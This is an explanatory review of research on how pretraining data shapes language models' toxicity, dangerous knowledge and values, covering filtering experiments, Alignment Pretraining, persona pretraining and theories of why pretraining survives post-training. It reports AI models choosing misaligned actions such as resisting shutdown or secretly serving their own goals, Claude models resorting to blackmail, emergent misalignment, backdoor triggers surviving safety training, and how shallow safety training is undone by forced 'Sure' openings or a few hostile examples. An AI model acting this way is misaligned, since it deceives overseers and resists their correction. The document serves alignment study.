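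Longpre and colleagues point out that in the Pile, books score high on both quality and toxicity, since they are well edited but contain swearing and sex. This can't fully explain the C4 results, because removing the highest-quality pages increased toxic output too. The toxicity results are also somewhat circular, since the researchers used the same company's classifier to filter the pages and to grade the models' output.

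They next removed whole sources from the Pile, one at a time. Removing Common Crawl, the Reddit-linked pages or books caused the largest drops in both toxic output and the models' ability to recognise toxicity. Removing Common Crawl also lowered question-answering scores by 4.9 per cent, more than any other removal, but it took away 27 per cent of the data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of losing that source from the effect of losing so much text.

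To test the effect of the corpus's age, the researchers also pretrained models on versions of C4 built from crawls ending in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then trained each model further on dated examples of news, Twitter and science tasks. Models did worse when their corpus was older or newer than the test material, even after further training on examples from the same year as that material. This is consistent with a corpus leaving traces that later training doesn't remove, but the tests measured accuracy, so they provide little evidence about whether an older corpus preserves older values.

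Longpre and colleagues conclude that filtering involves "non-trivial normative decisions". They recommend pretraining models to recognise toxicity and using later methods to curb toxic output.

### When some toxic text helped

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested what happens when developers follow that advice. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They raised the 4chan share from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance, then tried several ways of making the models less toxic.

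One of these methods was steering, which changes the network's internal activity. The researchers found a direction in that activity that separates toxic from harmless text, then pushed the activity away from the toxic side as the model wrote. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful output, training on example conversations, and training on pairs of better and worse answers. The scores below measure how toxic the output was on a set of prompts about minority groups, from 0 to 100 (most toxic).

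| Later correction | C4 only | With 10 per cent 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respect | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Pairs of answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without correction, the 4chan text made the model more toxic, as its corpus would suggest. With any of the corrections, the model trained on 4chan text was less toxic than the one trained without it. Under steering, this benefit was greatest at 10 per cent 4chan text and shrank with larger amounts. Strong steering also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, while weak steering had little effect on this ability.

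Li and colleagues propose that a network must fit many concepts into limited internal space. In their account, a network trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so a correction either fails or damages something else. More examples make the representation more distinct. In support, simple classifiers using the network's internal activity recognised toxic text slightly more accurately in the model trained with 4chan posts.

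This complicates the claim that a corpus specifies an assistant's behaviour. The corpus still affected behaviour after identical later training, as the resistance version predicts, but in the opposite direction from its effect on the base model. A curator who removed toxic text because the base model imitated it would have produced a more toxic assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* found a similar reversal with text about badly behaved AI, though nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

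The result doesn't justify adding 4chan to every corpus. The comparison began with C4, which contains less toxic material than many other corpora because its makers had removed pages with obscene words. The best amount of 4chan data may also differ for larger models, and Li and colleagues say that developers should determine it by experiment.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers have also begun to remove text to keep models from learning how to do dangerous things. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of technical vocabulary, which was 8 to 9 per cent of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier to recheck flagged documents in the last stage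 of training and restore the harmless ones.

The filtered models did much worse on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, which usually breaks safeguards added in post-training within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models remained resistant to such training after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

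That effect is much more durable than any in the experiments on politics or toxicity, but it concerns knowledge. A model can't easily recall a technical detail that its corpus never contained, but a disposition doesn't depend on particular documents in the same way. A model that has read no stories about AIs resisting shutdown has still read many about people who avoid death, and might apply the pattern to itself.

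Removing knowledge from the training data also doesn't necessarily make a model less likely to use that knowledge if it is supplied later. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use the missing information when it was in the prompt. They had not trained the models as assistants, so the experiment didn't test whether an assistant built from one would refuse to help.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried something similar in October 2026, when it removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the released model solved 81.0 per cent of the tasks on the company's test of exploiting software flaws. A similar version without the removals solved 90.5 per cent. Constantin's *Moonshot releases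 Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) gives the score of the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, as 33.3 per cent. The released model therefore kept about five sixths of the unfiltered version's improvement over K3.

According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, Moonshot started from the same pretrained base as K3 and removed the hacking material only from the later stages, midtraining and reinforcement learning. Whatever the base had learned about hacking was still there. Moonshot also kept general coding skills, and a model that understands software well can work out many attacks for itself. Removing dispositions may be more like this case than like removing facts about viruses, since a model can also infer dispositions from related material.

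### From mixture weights to values

Very little work examines how mixture weights affect a model's values. The studies that vary the weights measure loss and test scores, and the one that measures political views trains finished models on additional text. None of the experiments described here pretrained models on different shares of news, forums and books, gave them the same post-training, and then compared their opinions or how readily they deceived. *Alignment Pretraining* used this kind of design, but only for text about AI.

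Experiments on small models also don't show how large the effects would be in a commercial model. In Longpre and colleagues' study, the age of the corpus had little consistent effect on models with 20 million parameters but a clear effect on models with 1.5 billion, so larger models may be more sensitive to some properties of their training text. Wettig and colleagues warn that their predicted mixtures are sensitive to noise and may not transfer to models of other sizes. The largest model in the mixture studies' main results had 8 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has about 350 times as many.

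Some dispositions can't be studied at this scale. A model with 1 billion parameters can write an insult or agree with a political statement, but it could hardly carry out the long tasks with software tools in which Claude models resorted to blackmail.

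## Training experiments that change what the corpus says about AI

Developers usually tell an assistant that it is an AI, often in the first line of its prompt. Because a model's predictions depend on context, this label may make training texts about AI have more influence on what the model does next. In many of those texts, machines lie, seek power or resist shutdown.

Turner (2025), in *Self fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, warned that text about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, could help produce the behaviour it describes. This effect is called self-fulfilling misalignment. One of Turner's examples is a blog post predicting that powerful models will have bad goals. A model trained to predict that post may become more likely to have such goals.

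### Why the word "AI" might matter

The hypothesis concerns which characters behave badly in the corpus. In an invented example, human employees accept an order to stand down in 80 per cent of the stories about them, and AIs do so in 30 per cent of theirs. A base model that has learned both frequencies should comply 80 per cent of the time when its prompt describes an employee, and 30 per cent when it describes an AI. If a curator deletes the stories about AIs, the model's predictions of what an AI would do will have to come from the rest of the corpus, and its compliance when the prompt describes an AI will probably rise towards 80 per cent.

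Several readers of Turner's post were doubtful. One noted that Turner quoted a training passage that had strongly influenced a model's answer, about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but left out the passage ranked second. This reader thought the second passage suggested that models understand self-preservation without fiction about AIs. Others expected a sufficiently capable AI to work out deception for itself. Turner replied that the question is whether text describing AIs as deceptive makes a model more likely to deceive, not whether the model knows about deception. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes Turner calling the effect "pretty hypothetical".

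### What there is to read about AI

The evidence on how corpora portray AI is patchy. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites a finding by the journalist Alex Reisner that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's Llama were fiction. That figure doesn't show how many of the novels contain an AI or how those AIs behave.

News coverage of AI is better documented. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, studied 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. They had two language models state the moral of each story and classify its tone. The morals of North American stories were more often about risk, scepticism, greed and exploitation, and less often about progress or cooperation. About 33 per cent of North American stories were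 negative in tone, compared with 13 to 15 per cent in the other regions.

North American journalists may not be especially worried about AI, though. Their articles on other subjects were even more negative, at 41 per cent. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions fell from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0.

Piper and Pearman did not study training corpora, but English web text comes disproportionately from the United States, so a model is probably trained on a good deal of this cautious coverage. The model may not learn much about disobedient machines from it, because their cautionary category includes ethics and regulation. An article about a company misusing AI can be gloomy without describing an AI that disobeys.

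Corpora also contain research and argument about AI safety, which describes misaligned behaviour in detail. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues built a filter that flagged 9.3 per cent of their pretraining data as text about AI. The true share is probably lower, because they accepted many false positives to miss as little as possible.

### Four models with different reading about AI

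Tice and colleagues tested Turner's hypothesis on four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model trained on the ordinary corpus, another on the filtered corpus, and the other two on the ordinary corpus plus synthetic documents equal to about 1 per cent of its tokens. One of these two models got documents in which AIs behaved badly, and the other got documents in which they behaved well.

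The filter dropped any document containing a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "large language models". It also dropped documents that paired a word like "robot" with a word like "kills" or "dangerous". The researchers then repeated other pages so that both corpora were the same size.

To measure the result, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 texts about AI safety and had it write 4,174 questions. Each puts an AI in a difficult situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the new model faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The misaligned action usually brings the AI some advantage, such as survival or more resources.

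Claude based 2,671 of the questions on articles, essays and podcast transcripts, and the other 1,503 on a textbook. For each article question, other language models wrote an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar choice and acts well, and about as many in which it acts badly. The documents included news reports, research papers and film summaries. The researchers generated no documents for the textbook questions, so they could use those questions to test whether any effect carried over.

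The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. For the last column, the prompt told the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Corpus | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
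| Misaligned stories added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned stories added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Only the comparison between the ordinary and filtered corpora tests the effect of what people have written about AI. Removing that text, which nobody had written as instructions for this model, lowered the base model's rate of misaligned choices by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. This result directly supports the origin version of the thesis.

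The size of the effect is uncertain. The filter also removed a lot of harmless writing about software and robots, so removing the stories of bad AIs may not be what made the difference. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that guesses or always picks the first option scores 50 per cent. The model trained on the ordinary corpus had the strongest preference for one position, which may have pulled its score up towards 50 per cent and widened the gap. The researchers trained each model only once, at about $35,000 each, so some of the gap could be chance.

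For the same reason, the rise from 45 to 51 per cent with misaligned stories is weak evidence. Guessing would produce a score of 51 per cent, and the textbook score didn't change.

The fall to 9 per cent with aligned stories is much too large to dismiss in this way, and it carried over to the textbook questions. But the same model wrote both the article and textbook questions, in the same format and on similar subjects. The synthetic documents were also unusually close to the test, because the models that wrote them started from the article questions.

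A further experiment suggests that this closeness mattered. The researchers instead added fiction in midtraining, including public-domain novels rewritten to feature a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The fiction improved the scores far less than the targeted documents did. Tice and colleagues suggest this may be because novels devote most of their words to plot and scenery, or because a small model can't apply lessons from everyday adventures to high-stakes decisions. Either way, the 9 per cent figure shows the effect of thousands of documents about nearly the same dilemma, and adding a few more novels with good AI characters might have very little effect.

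The questions are clear enough. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1 per cent of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 per cent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. But the test can't measure whether aligned stories would improve a stronger model that already makes almost no mistakes on it. The test also measures only which of two written options a model chooses.

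### What post-training left in place

All four models received the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, the model whose corpus included aligned stories still chose the misaligned action 25 percentage points less often than the model with the ordinary corpus.

That result fits the default version of the thesis better than the resistance version, which holds that the corpus's influence survives training against it. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned toxic language and dangerous requests from users, while the test concerned deception, power-seeking and shutdown, so post-training gave little direct guidance on the subjects tested. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. They also left out reinforcement learning, which now makes up a large part of post-training at the leading companies.

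They also ran the test on models from other developers. Olmo 2, an open model of about the same size trained without any of the special documents, chose the misaligned action 8 per cent of the time with the same prompt. Its corpus, post-training and amount of training text all differ, so the comparison can't show why its rate was low. But conventional training can evidently reach the same score, and the 34 per cent baseline may make the benefit of aligned stories look larger than it would be in a better-trained model.

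### Bad examples, early and late

After post-training, the model trained with misaligned stories was at 21 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained without them. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to suppress in later training, which is also how other researchers explained the 4chan experiment.

The reversal depended on when the stories appeared. The researchers made two more models from the ordinary model's pretraining run, adding misaligned stories to one only in midtraining and to the other only in an extra billion tokens at the end. As base models, these chose the misaligned action on 67 and 74 per cent of the article questions. Both figures are far above chance, so they are better evidence than the original 51 per cent that stories of bad AIs can make a model choose misaligned actions. After post-training,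 the two models still chose the misaligned action more often than the ordinary one, at 42 and 43 per cent.

Easier suppression in post-training can't fully explain the reversal. The model trained on misaligned stories from the start began to improve early in midtraining, before any post-training, while the stories still made up the same share of its training text. The researchers found no obvious fault in their set-up that would explain this.

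Aligned stories helped at whichever stage of training the researchers added them. Adding them only in midtraining used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens and left the post-trained model at 14 per cent. Adding the same amount at the very end left it at 9 per cent. The models trained with aligned stories averaged 2 to 4 points lower on tests of general ability. OpenAI has since run a larger test of the same documents, and Anthropic reports that documents written to reflect its constitution help reduce misaligned behaviour in Claude.

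Tice and colleagues then trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, unrelated to conduct, to see whether the models would revert to their behaviour from before post-training. In general, each model kept roughly the rate it had at the end of post-training. The benefit of the aligned stories lasted, but so did the improvement that post-training had made in the ordinary model. This is evidence against the idea that behaviour learned from the corpus returns whenever a developer trains a model on something else.

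More hostile training, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports, did undo the benefit. Earlier work had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This happened in all four models, and the aligned stories gave no consistent protection.

The stories also seem to have changed a fairly narrow set of decisions. The four base models hardly differed on a test of broad personality traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. The base model with aligned stories scored lower than the ordinary one on manipulativeness and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of that difference.

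### Adding the assistant's own voice

A developer can also add text written in the voice of the intended assistant, instead of stories about other AIs. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model read part of a web page and write a short first-person comment on it, guided by a constitution the researchers supplied. They inserted the comment at a random point in the page, preceded by a special marker that later introduces the assistant's replies in conversation. A model trained on these pages learns to predict both the page and what the assistant would think of it.

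The researchers added comments to about 10 per cent of documents. Half of these documents, by volume, were pages that a classifier had marked as harmful, and the rest were a random selection of harmless ones. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55 per cent of the training text.

The main experiment compared five models with 3 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. Two were baselines without comments, one trained on the ordinary corpus and one that learned nothing from the harmful pages. The other three had comments throughout pretraining, only in its final stage, or in both. All five then had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations with replies written to follow the constitution, so any difference between them should come from pretraining.

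On a four-choice test of whether a model follows the constitution, the model with comments throughout pretraining scored 66.7 per cent and the ordinary baseline 55.2. On moral dilemmas not used in training, it chose the risky action 18.2 points less often. Adding comments only at the end brought no such improvement on the dilemmas, and neither did removing the harmful pages. Late comments did make the model harder to trick into helping with harmful requests.

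Timing therefore mattered more for Minder and colleagues' comments than for Tice and colleagues' aligned stories, which worked well even when added in the last billion tokens. This may be because Tice and colleagues tested models on dilemmas that their documents had covered, whereas Minder and colleagues used dilemmas that their comments had not targeted.

Before post-training, the comments had almost no visible effect. The commented model scored 52.1 per cent on the constitution test and the baseline 49.3, a difference that could easily be chance, and the gap on the dilemmas was 2.8 points. Both gaps grew once post-training connected the assistant to the voice in the comments. When the researchers used the same prompts but kept the original replies, which were in a different style, the advantage on the dilemmas did not appear. An audit of the base model alone could have missed the comments'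 effect.

In one experiment directly relevant to the default version of the thesis, researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then gave the models prompts to which that article applied. On average across five articles, the commented model still cited the missing article at 21 per cent of its usual rate, while the ordinary model never cited it. The commented model had filled a gap in its post-training with something it learned only in pretraining, although a model can cite a rule without obeying it.

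In Minder and colleagues' experiments, post-training with replies written to follow the constitution improved every model's scores on the constitution test and the dilemmas, including the baselines that had never seen a comment. This makes it hard to accept their stronger conclusion that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining".

The method also failed in an important category, dilemmas about resisting human attempts to modify the AI, where the ordinary baseline chose the risky action least often. A model with firmer values may be more likely to resist changes to them, but that is only a guess.

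The benefit on the dilemmas grew from 2.2 points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 18.2 in the larger one, which was also trained on five times as much text. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The test is also imperfect. Minder and colleagues used another model to check the dilemmas' original labels for risky behaviour, and kept only the 42.8 per cent that it judged clearly correct. As with the aligned stories, someone wrote the added text for a purpose, so the experiment is better evidence of how well a curator can specify an assistant through the corpus than of how strongly ordinary scraped text does so.

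### Whether to write less about dangerous AI

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* responds to the concern that people who warn about AI add to the danger if stories about bad AIs make real ones worse. The group publishes scenarios about AI, including one that Tice and colleagues used as a source of test questions. It argues that anything it writes is "a drop in the ocean" beside all the other stories about good and bad AIs and people, and that developers should clean their data if the effect turns out to matter.

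The amount of text used in these experiments supports the point about scale. Tice and colleagues' aligned stories totalled about 5.5 billion tokens, roughly the length of 40,000 novels. Half a billion tokens also worked, but that is still about 4,000 novels' worth of text, all about how AIs behave.

Turner agrees that interventions should target training rather than what people say to one another. One reader of the post added that if text about misaligned AI does make training dangerous, developers can learn of the danger only if somebody writes about it. Another suggested that sites that publish such discussions should block crawlers, as many news publishers already do.

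Filtering the corpus could also make an AI worse at recognising deception in other AIs, an ability developers may want. But they may not need to remove much. When Tice and colleagues added aligned stories to the training data, the rate of misaligned choices after post-training was 9 per cent with the ordinary corpus and 7 per cent with the filtered one.

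## Theory of why pretraining might outlast later training

In several training experiments, differences in the corpus still affected behaviour after identical post-training, but the experiments didn't establish why. Researchers have proposed three explanations, based on the mathematics of reward training, on the relative sizes of the datasets, and on the many characters a base model can imitate. A related hypothesis holds that post-training changes little more than style.

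### Reward training with a penalty for change

In reinforcement learning, developers often combine the reward for each answer with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a fixed copy saved before this stage. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without the penalty, a model can collapse onto a narrow set of answers that exploit mistakes in the scoring. For any given prompt, training tries to maximise

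average reward − β × D(π, π₀)

Here π(y) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer y, and π₀(y) is the reference model's probability. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's answers, which is zero when the two models agree. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the only solution:

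π(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reference is a base model that gives a bad answer with probability 0.9 and a good one with probability 0.1. The reward is 0 for the bad answer and 1 for the good one. If β is 0.5, the good answer's weight is 0.1 × e², or about 0.739, and the bad answer's is still 0.9. The good answer's probability is therefore 0.739/1.639, or about 0.45. Raising it further would add more to the penalty than to the reward.

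| Probability of the good answer | Average reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (no change) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.45 (the optimum) | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.15 | −0.15 |

With β at 0.1, the good answer's weight rises to about 2,200 and its probability exceeds 0.999. The prior therefore has a large effect only when the reward is weak relative to the penalty.

The same formula applies to the two invented shutdown models, which resisted with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.54. If accepting shutdown earns a reward of 1 and β is 0.5, their rates of resistance fall to 24 and 14 per cent. At a β of 0.1, they fall to about 1 in 9,400 and 1 in 18,900. The first model's odds of resistance remain twice the second's at any β, as the resistance version of the thesis predicts, but a low enough β makes the difference between their rates too small to matter.

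*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes a common practice of adjusting β during training to keep the divergence near a target, rather than fixing it in advance. The target effectively limits how much training can change the model, and correcting a bad starting point uses up more of the allowed change. Making a good answer certain requires a divergence of 2.30 if its initial probability is 0.1, but only 0.69 if it is 0.5.

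If no reward distinguishes between the answers to a prompt, the reward term cancels and π equals π₀. Rewards for good cooking advice therefore don't change the odds that the model resists shutdown. This is the default version of the thesis in mathematical form. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the pretrained model as a Bayesian prior and the reward as evidence that updates it. But the formula handles each prompt separately, while a network uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on cooking could change the answers about shutdown in ways the formula doesn't predict.

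Real training departs from the formula in other ways. Fan notes that the usual algorithms only approximate the optimum. The reference model has usually already learned from example conversations, so π₀ reflects those as well as the corpus. The program can reward only the answers that the model produces. At a β of 0.1, the formula would raise a good answer from one in a million to about 2 per cent, but the model might never write that answer during training.

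### Elasticity and the size of the corpus

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that the pretraining corpus has a lasting influence because it is much larger than the post-training data. They use "elasticity" to mean a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour under further training.

The argument treats training as compression. An ideal code uses 3 bits for a token the model expected with probability 1/8 and 1 bit for a token it expected with probability 1/2, so better prediction means a shorter file. A network of limited size can't fit all its data perfectly, and it saves the most space by fitting the largest dataset well.

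In their theorem, Ji and colleagues represent the corpus as a large dataset and post-training as a small one, then add a much smaller third set of text. As the third set grows, the model's compression of the small dataset changes faster than its compression of the large one, roughly in proportion to the ratio of their sizes. If the corpus has a trillion tokens and the post-training data a billion, compression of the post-training data would change about a thousand times as fast, up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker one further. They interpret the result to mean that a little extra training damages what the model learned in post-training long before it affects what the model learned from the corpus.

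The theorem assumes that the model learns all three datasets together, but developers train on them in sequence. This may favour recent text, as Waight and colleagues cautioned about their propaganda experiment. The theorem also assumes that the datasets are independent and that the probabilities of responses in each follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues call this last assumption the main limitation of their theory.

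The elasticity paper also has a problem with a sign. It defines a "normalised" compression rate as a constant minus the ordinary rate, and a lower ordinary rate means better compression. A rise in the normalised rate should therefore mean that the model fits the data better, but the paper interprets it as a worse fit. The proof uses the definition as written, so it doesn't establish that added text damages what the model learned in post-training. The case for elasticity therefore depends mainly on the experiments.

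To test resistance to post-training, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models and saved a snapshot after each third of the data. They then trained earlier snapshots on answers written by later ones, and later snapshots on answers written by earlier ones. Training later snapshots on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. For Llama2-7B trained on general instructions, the loss was 0.167 when the third snapshot was trained on the first one's answers, and 0.235 in the reverse case. Other gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

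These losses don't clearly measure resistance. The two directions use different target texts, and less predictable text has a higher minimum loss whichever model trains on it. The later snapshots may simply have written more varied answers. The test also compares fine-tuned snapshots with one another and never trains a model back towards the base model's own answers.

Their other main experiment tested whether models rebound. They trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. They did the same with safe and unsafe conversations. Models given more positive or safe examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower after the opposite training. The fall then slowed, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models nearing their pretrained behaviour. The initial fall was also faster in larger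 models and in models pretrained on more text.

A model trained on negative reviews should become more negative even if it has no tendency to return to the behaviour it learned from the corpus. Extra positive training led to a worse final score, which is more surprising and is better evidence for a rebound. Ji and colleagues also reversed the order, training on negative reviews first, and saw the same pattern.

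Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer another explanation for it. They split the effect of each training step into a part that depends on the new data and a part that depends on the model's current answers, which they call the rebound force. In their simplest case,

rebound = −s × N₊ + (1 − s) × N₋

where s is the probability that the model will give an aligned answer. N₊ and N₋ measure how concentrated the next token is in aligned and misaligned answers, from near 0 (widely spread) to 1 (always the same token). Suppose s is 0.9 and misaligned answers are spread evenly over ten possible tokens, so N₋ is 0.1. If every aligned answer uses the same token, the rebound is −0.89. If aligned answers are also spread over ten tokens, it is only −0.08.

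The formula has no term for the size of the corpus. It predicts that safety training on repetitive refusals will wear off faster than training on varied ones. Huang and colleagues found this to be so, even when the later training used harmless instructions. They also found that models trained to misbehave returned to normal within a few steps of harmless training.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues trained models one way, reversed the training until behaviour was back near its starting point, and then repeated the original training. The models relearned faster if the first round had been longer. Post-training had therefore left a trace after its visible effect was gone, so the models had not simply returned to their pretrained state. The researchers describe their results only as consistent with the theory because they couldn't measure the forces directly, and they don't know whether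 the theory holds at industrial scale.

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found partial support for elasticity. From 15,000 harmless examples, they chose the 3,000 that would change an aligned model most and another 3,000 that would change it moderately. Training on the first group left Qwen-2.5-7B closer to its pretrained version, with a divergence of 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the second group. Attacks designed to get harmful answers succeeded 18.4 per cent of the time after training on the first group and 5.8 per cent after training on the second. But the examples in the first group tended to require very short answers from a model used to writing long ones, so this difference in format may explain much of the change.

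Further training doesn't always return a model to its pretrained behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, models generally kept their post-training behaviour after harmless training on other subjects. Elasticity may depend on the kind of new data as well as its amount.

### A base model's many characters

Marks and colleagues don't claim to have originated the idea that post-training selects the assistant from a base model's many characters. *llms roleplay characters*, an introduction for general readers, recommends the earlier essays *Simulators* (2022) by the pseudonymous writer janus and *the void* (2025) by nostalgebraist.

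In the formal version, the base model has a probability for each kind of character the assistant might be. Every training example raises the probability of characters who would have given that answer:

new probability ∝ old probability × chance that this character gives the answer

This theory could explain emergent misalignment, such as when a model trained to write insecure code expresses a wish to harm people. In a hypothetical case, the training examples show the assistant planting a security flaw without being asked.

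| Character | Probability before | Chance of planting a flaw | After one example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest helper | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.20 | under 0.01 |
| Careless programmer | 0.015 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Saboteur | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

Two examples are enough to make the saboteur the most likely character, and a saboteur behaves badly in other conversations too. If the user had asked for insecure code, an honest helper would also have written it, so the example would be weak evidence of character. Marks and colleagues report that adding such a request to the training prompts prevents the broader misbehaviour, even though the code is the same. They also cite a model trained to use archaic names for birds, which then said that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century.

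Studies of models' internal activity support the account too. In GPT-4o, the pattern that most strongly controlled emergent misalignment was also active on pretraining text that quoted morally questionable characters. On this view, human-like behaviour needs no special training. In the *persona selection model*, a short summary of the theory, Anthropic writes that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that isn't human-like.

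One reader of the post by Marks and colleagues objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so if training on it had produced a careless but kind model, supporters could have counted that as a success for the theory. The table illustrates the problem, because if careless programmers also introduced flaws half the time, they would remain three times as likely as saboteurs after any number of examples. Nobody has measured these probabilities in a real model. The post's author replied that the training examples looked malicious rather than careless, and the critic admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away.

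Emergent misalignment is also less general than the first reports suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the effect reappeared in GPT-4o but was consistent in only two of 12 open models, and that it occurred mostly in the largest models. This may be because smaller models represent characters less well, but the theory didn't specify in advance how large a model must be to show the effect.

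Post-training can also change more than the assistant's replies. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide whether the user asked a harmless probability question or asked for help poisoning a city's water. The model completed the message with the coin flip that led to the harmless question 88 per cent of the time, and with the other result 1 per cent of the time. Across many versions of the test, its base model generally treated the two results as equally likely. The assistant's preferences may have affected the model's predictions of other text, or post-training may have created something new.

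Marks and colleagues think much longer post-training could make models less like any character in the corpus, though they saw no sign of this in 2025. A commenter on the post expects heavy reinforcement learning to distort the assistant's character gradually instead of replacing it with another.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

According to Huang and colleagues, the 2023 paper *LIMA* introduced the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that post-training mainly changes the style of a model's output, while the model's core abilities come from pretraining. On this view, developers can turn a base model into an assistant with relatively few examples, but they can't use post-training to teach it much that it didn't already know.

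*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) summarises evidence that safety training, at least, is shallow. Its effects are concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply, and further training on as few as ten hostile examples can undo them. To see why the opening matters, suppose a model gives harmful help in 95 per cent of replies that begin with "Sure" and 5 per cent of those that begin with "Sorry". If post-training changes only the share of "Sure" openings, from 90 to 2 per cent, harmful help falls from 86 to about 7 per cent of replies. An attacker who can force the reply to begin with "Sure" raises it to 95 per cent.

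Later evidence contradicts the broad form of the hypothesis. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles appeared to acquire the ability from scratch. They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, outside any conversation, the start of a document with instructions for making anthrax, and the model always changed the subject. A change limited to the assistant's conversational style wouldn't have that effect.

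Fine-tuning can also leave lasting dispositions. *Beyond Safe Data* cites work in which researchers trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, and the behaviour survived later safety training. The order of training alone therefore can't explain which behaviours last.

### Where the accounts disagree

These accounts can all be partly right, but some experiments could separate them. Suppose a developer trains two base models on text with the same mix of views, one on ten times as much text as the other, until both give the same probabilities for the same answers. The reward formula predicts no difference between them after identical reward training, because the formula depends only on those probabilities. Elasticity predicts that the model trained on more text will return to its old behaviour more readily. Ji and colleagues' comparison came close to this test, but the models given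 more text had also trained for longer and may have differed in other ways.

The character account makes its most distinctive predictions about situations that post-training didn't cover. If a developer rewards a model for admitting mistakes in code, the reward formula doesn't cover its tax advice. The character account predicts that the model will become more honest there too, because a programmer who admits mistakes is probably honest about other things. It also predicts a smaller gain in honesty if the training prompts tell the model to admit mistakes, since a dishonest character might also admit them when told to.

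If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, a model's honesty should depend heavily on how its reply begins. Researchers could test this by starting a reply with a dishonest sentence and checking whether the model corrects it or continues the lie.

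## Comparing models before and after post-training

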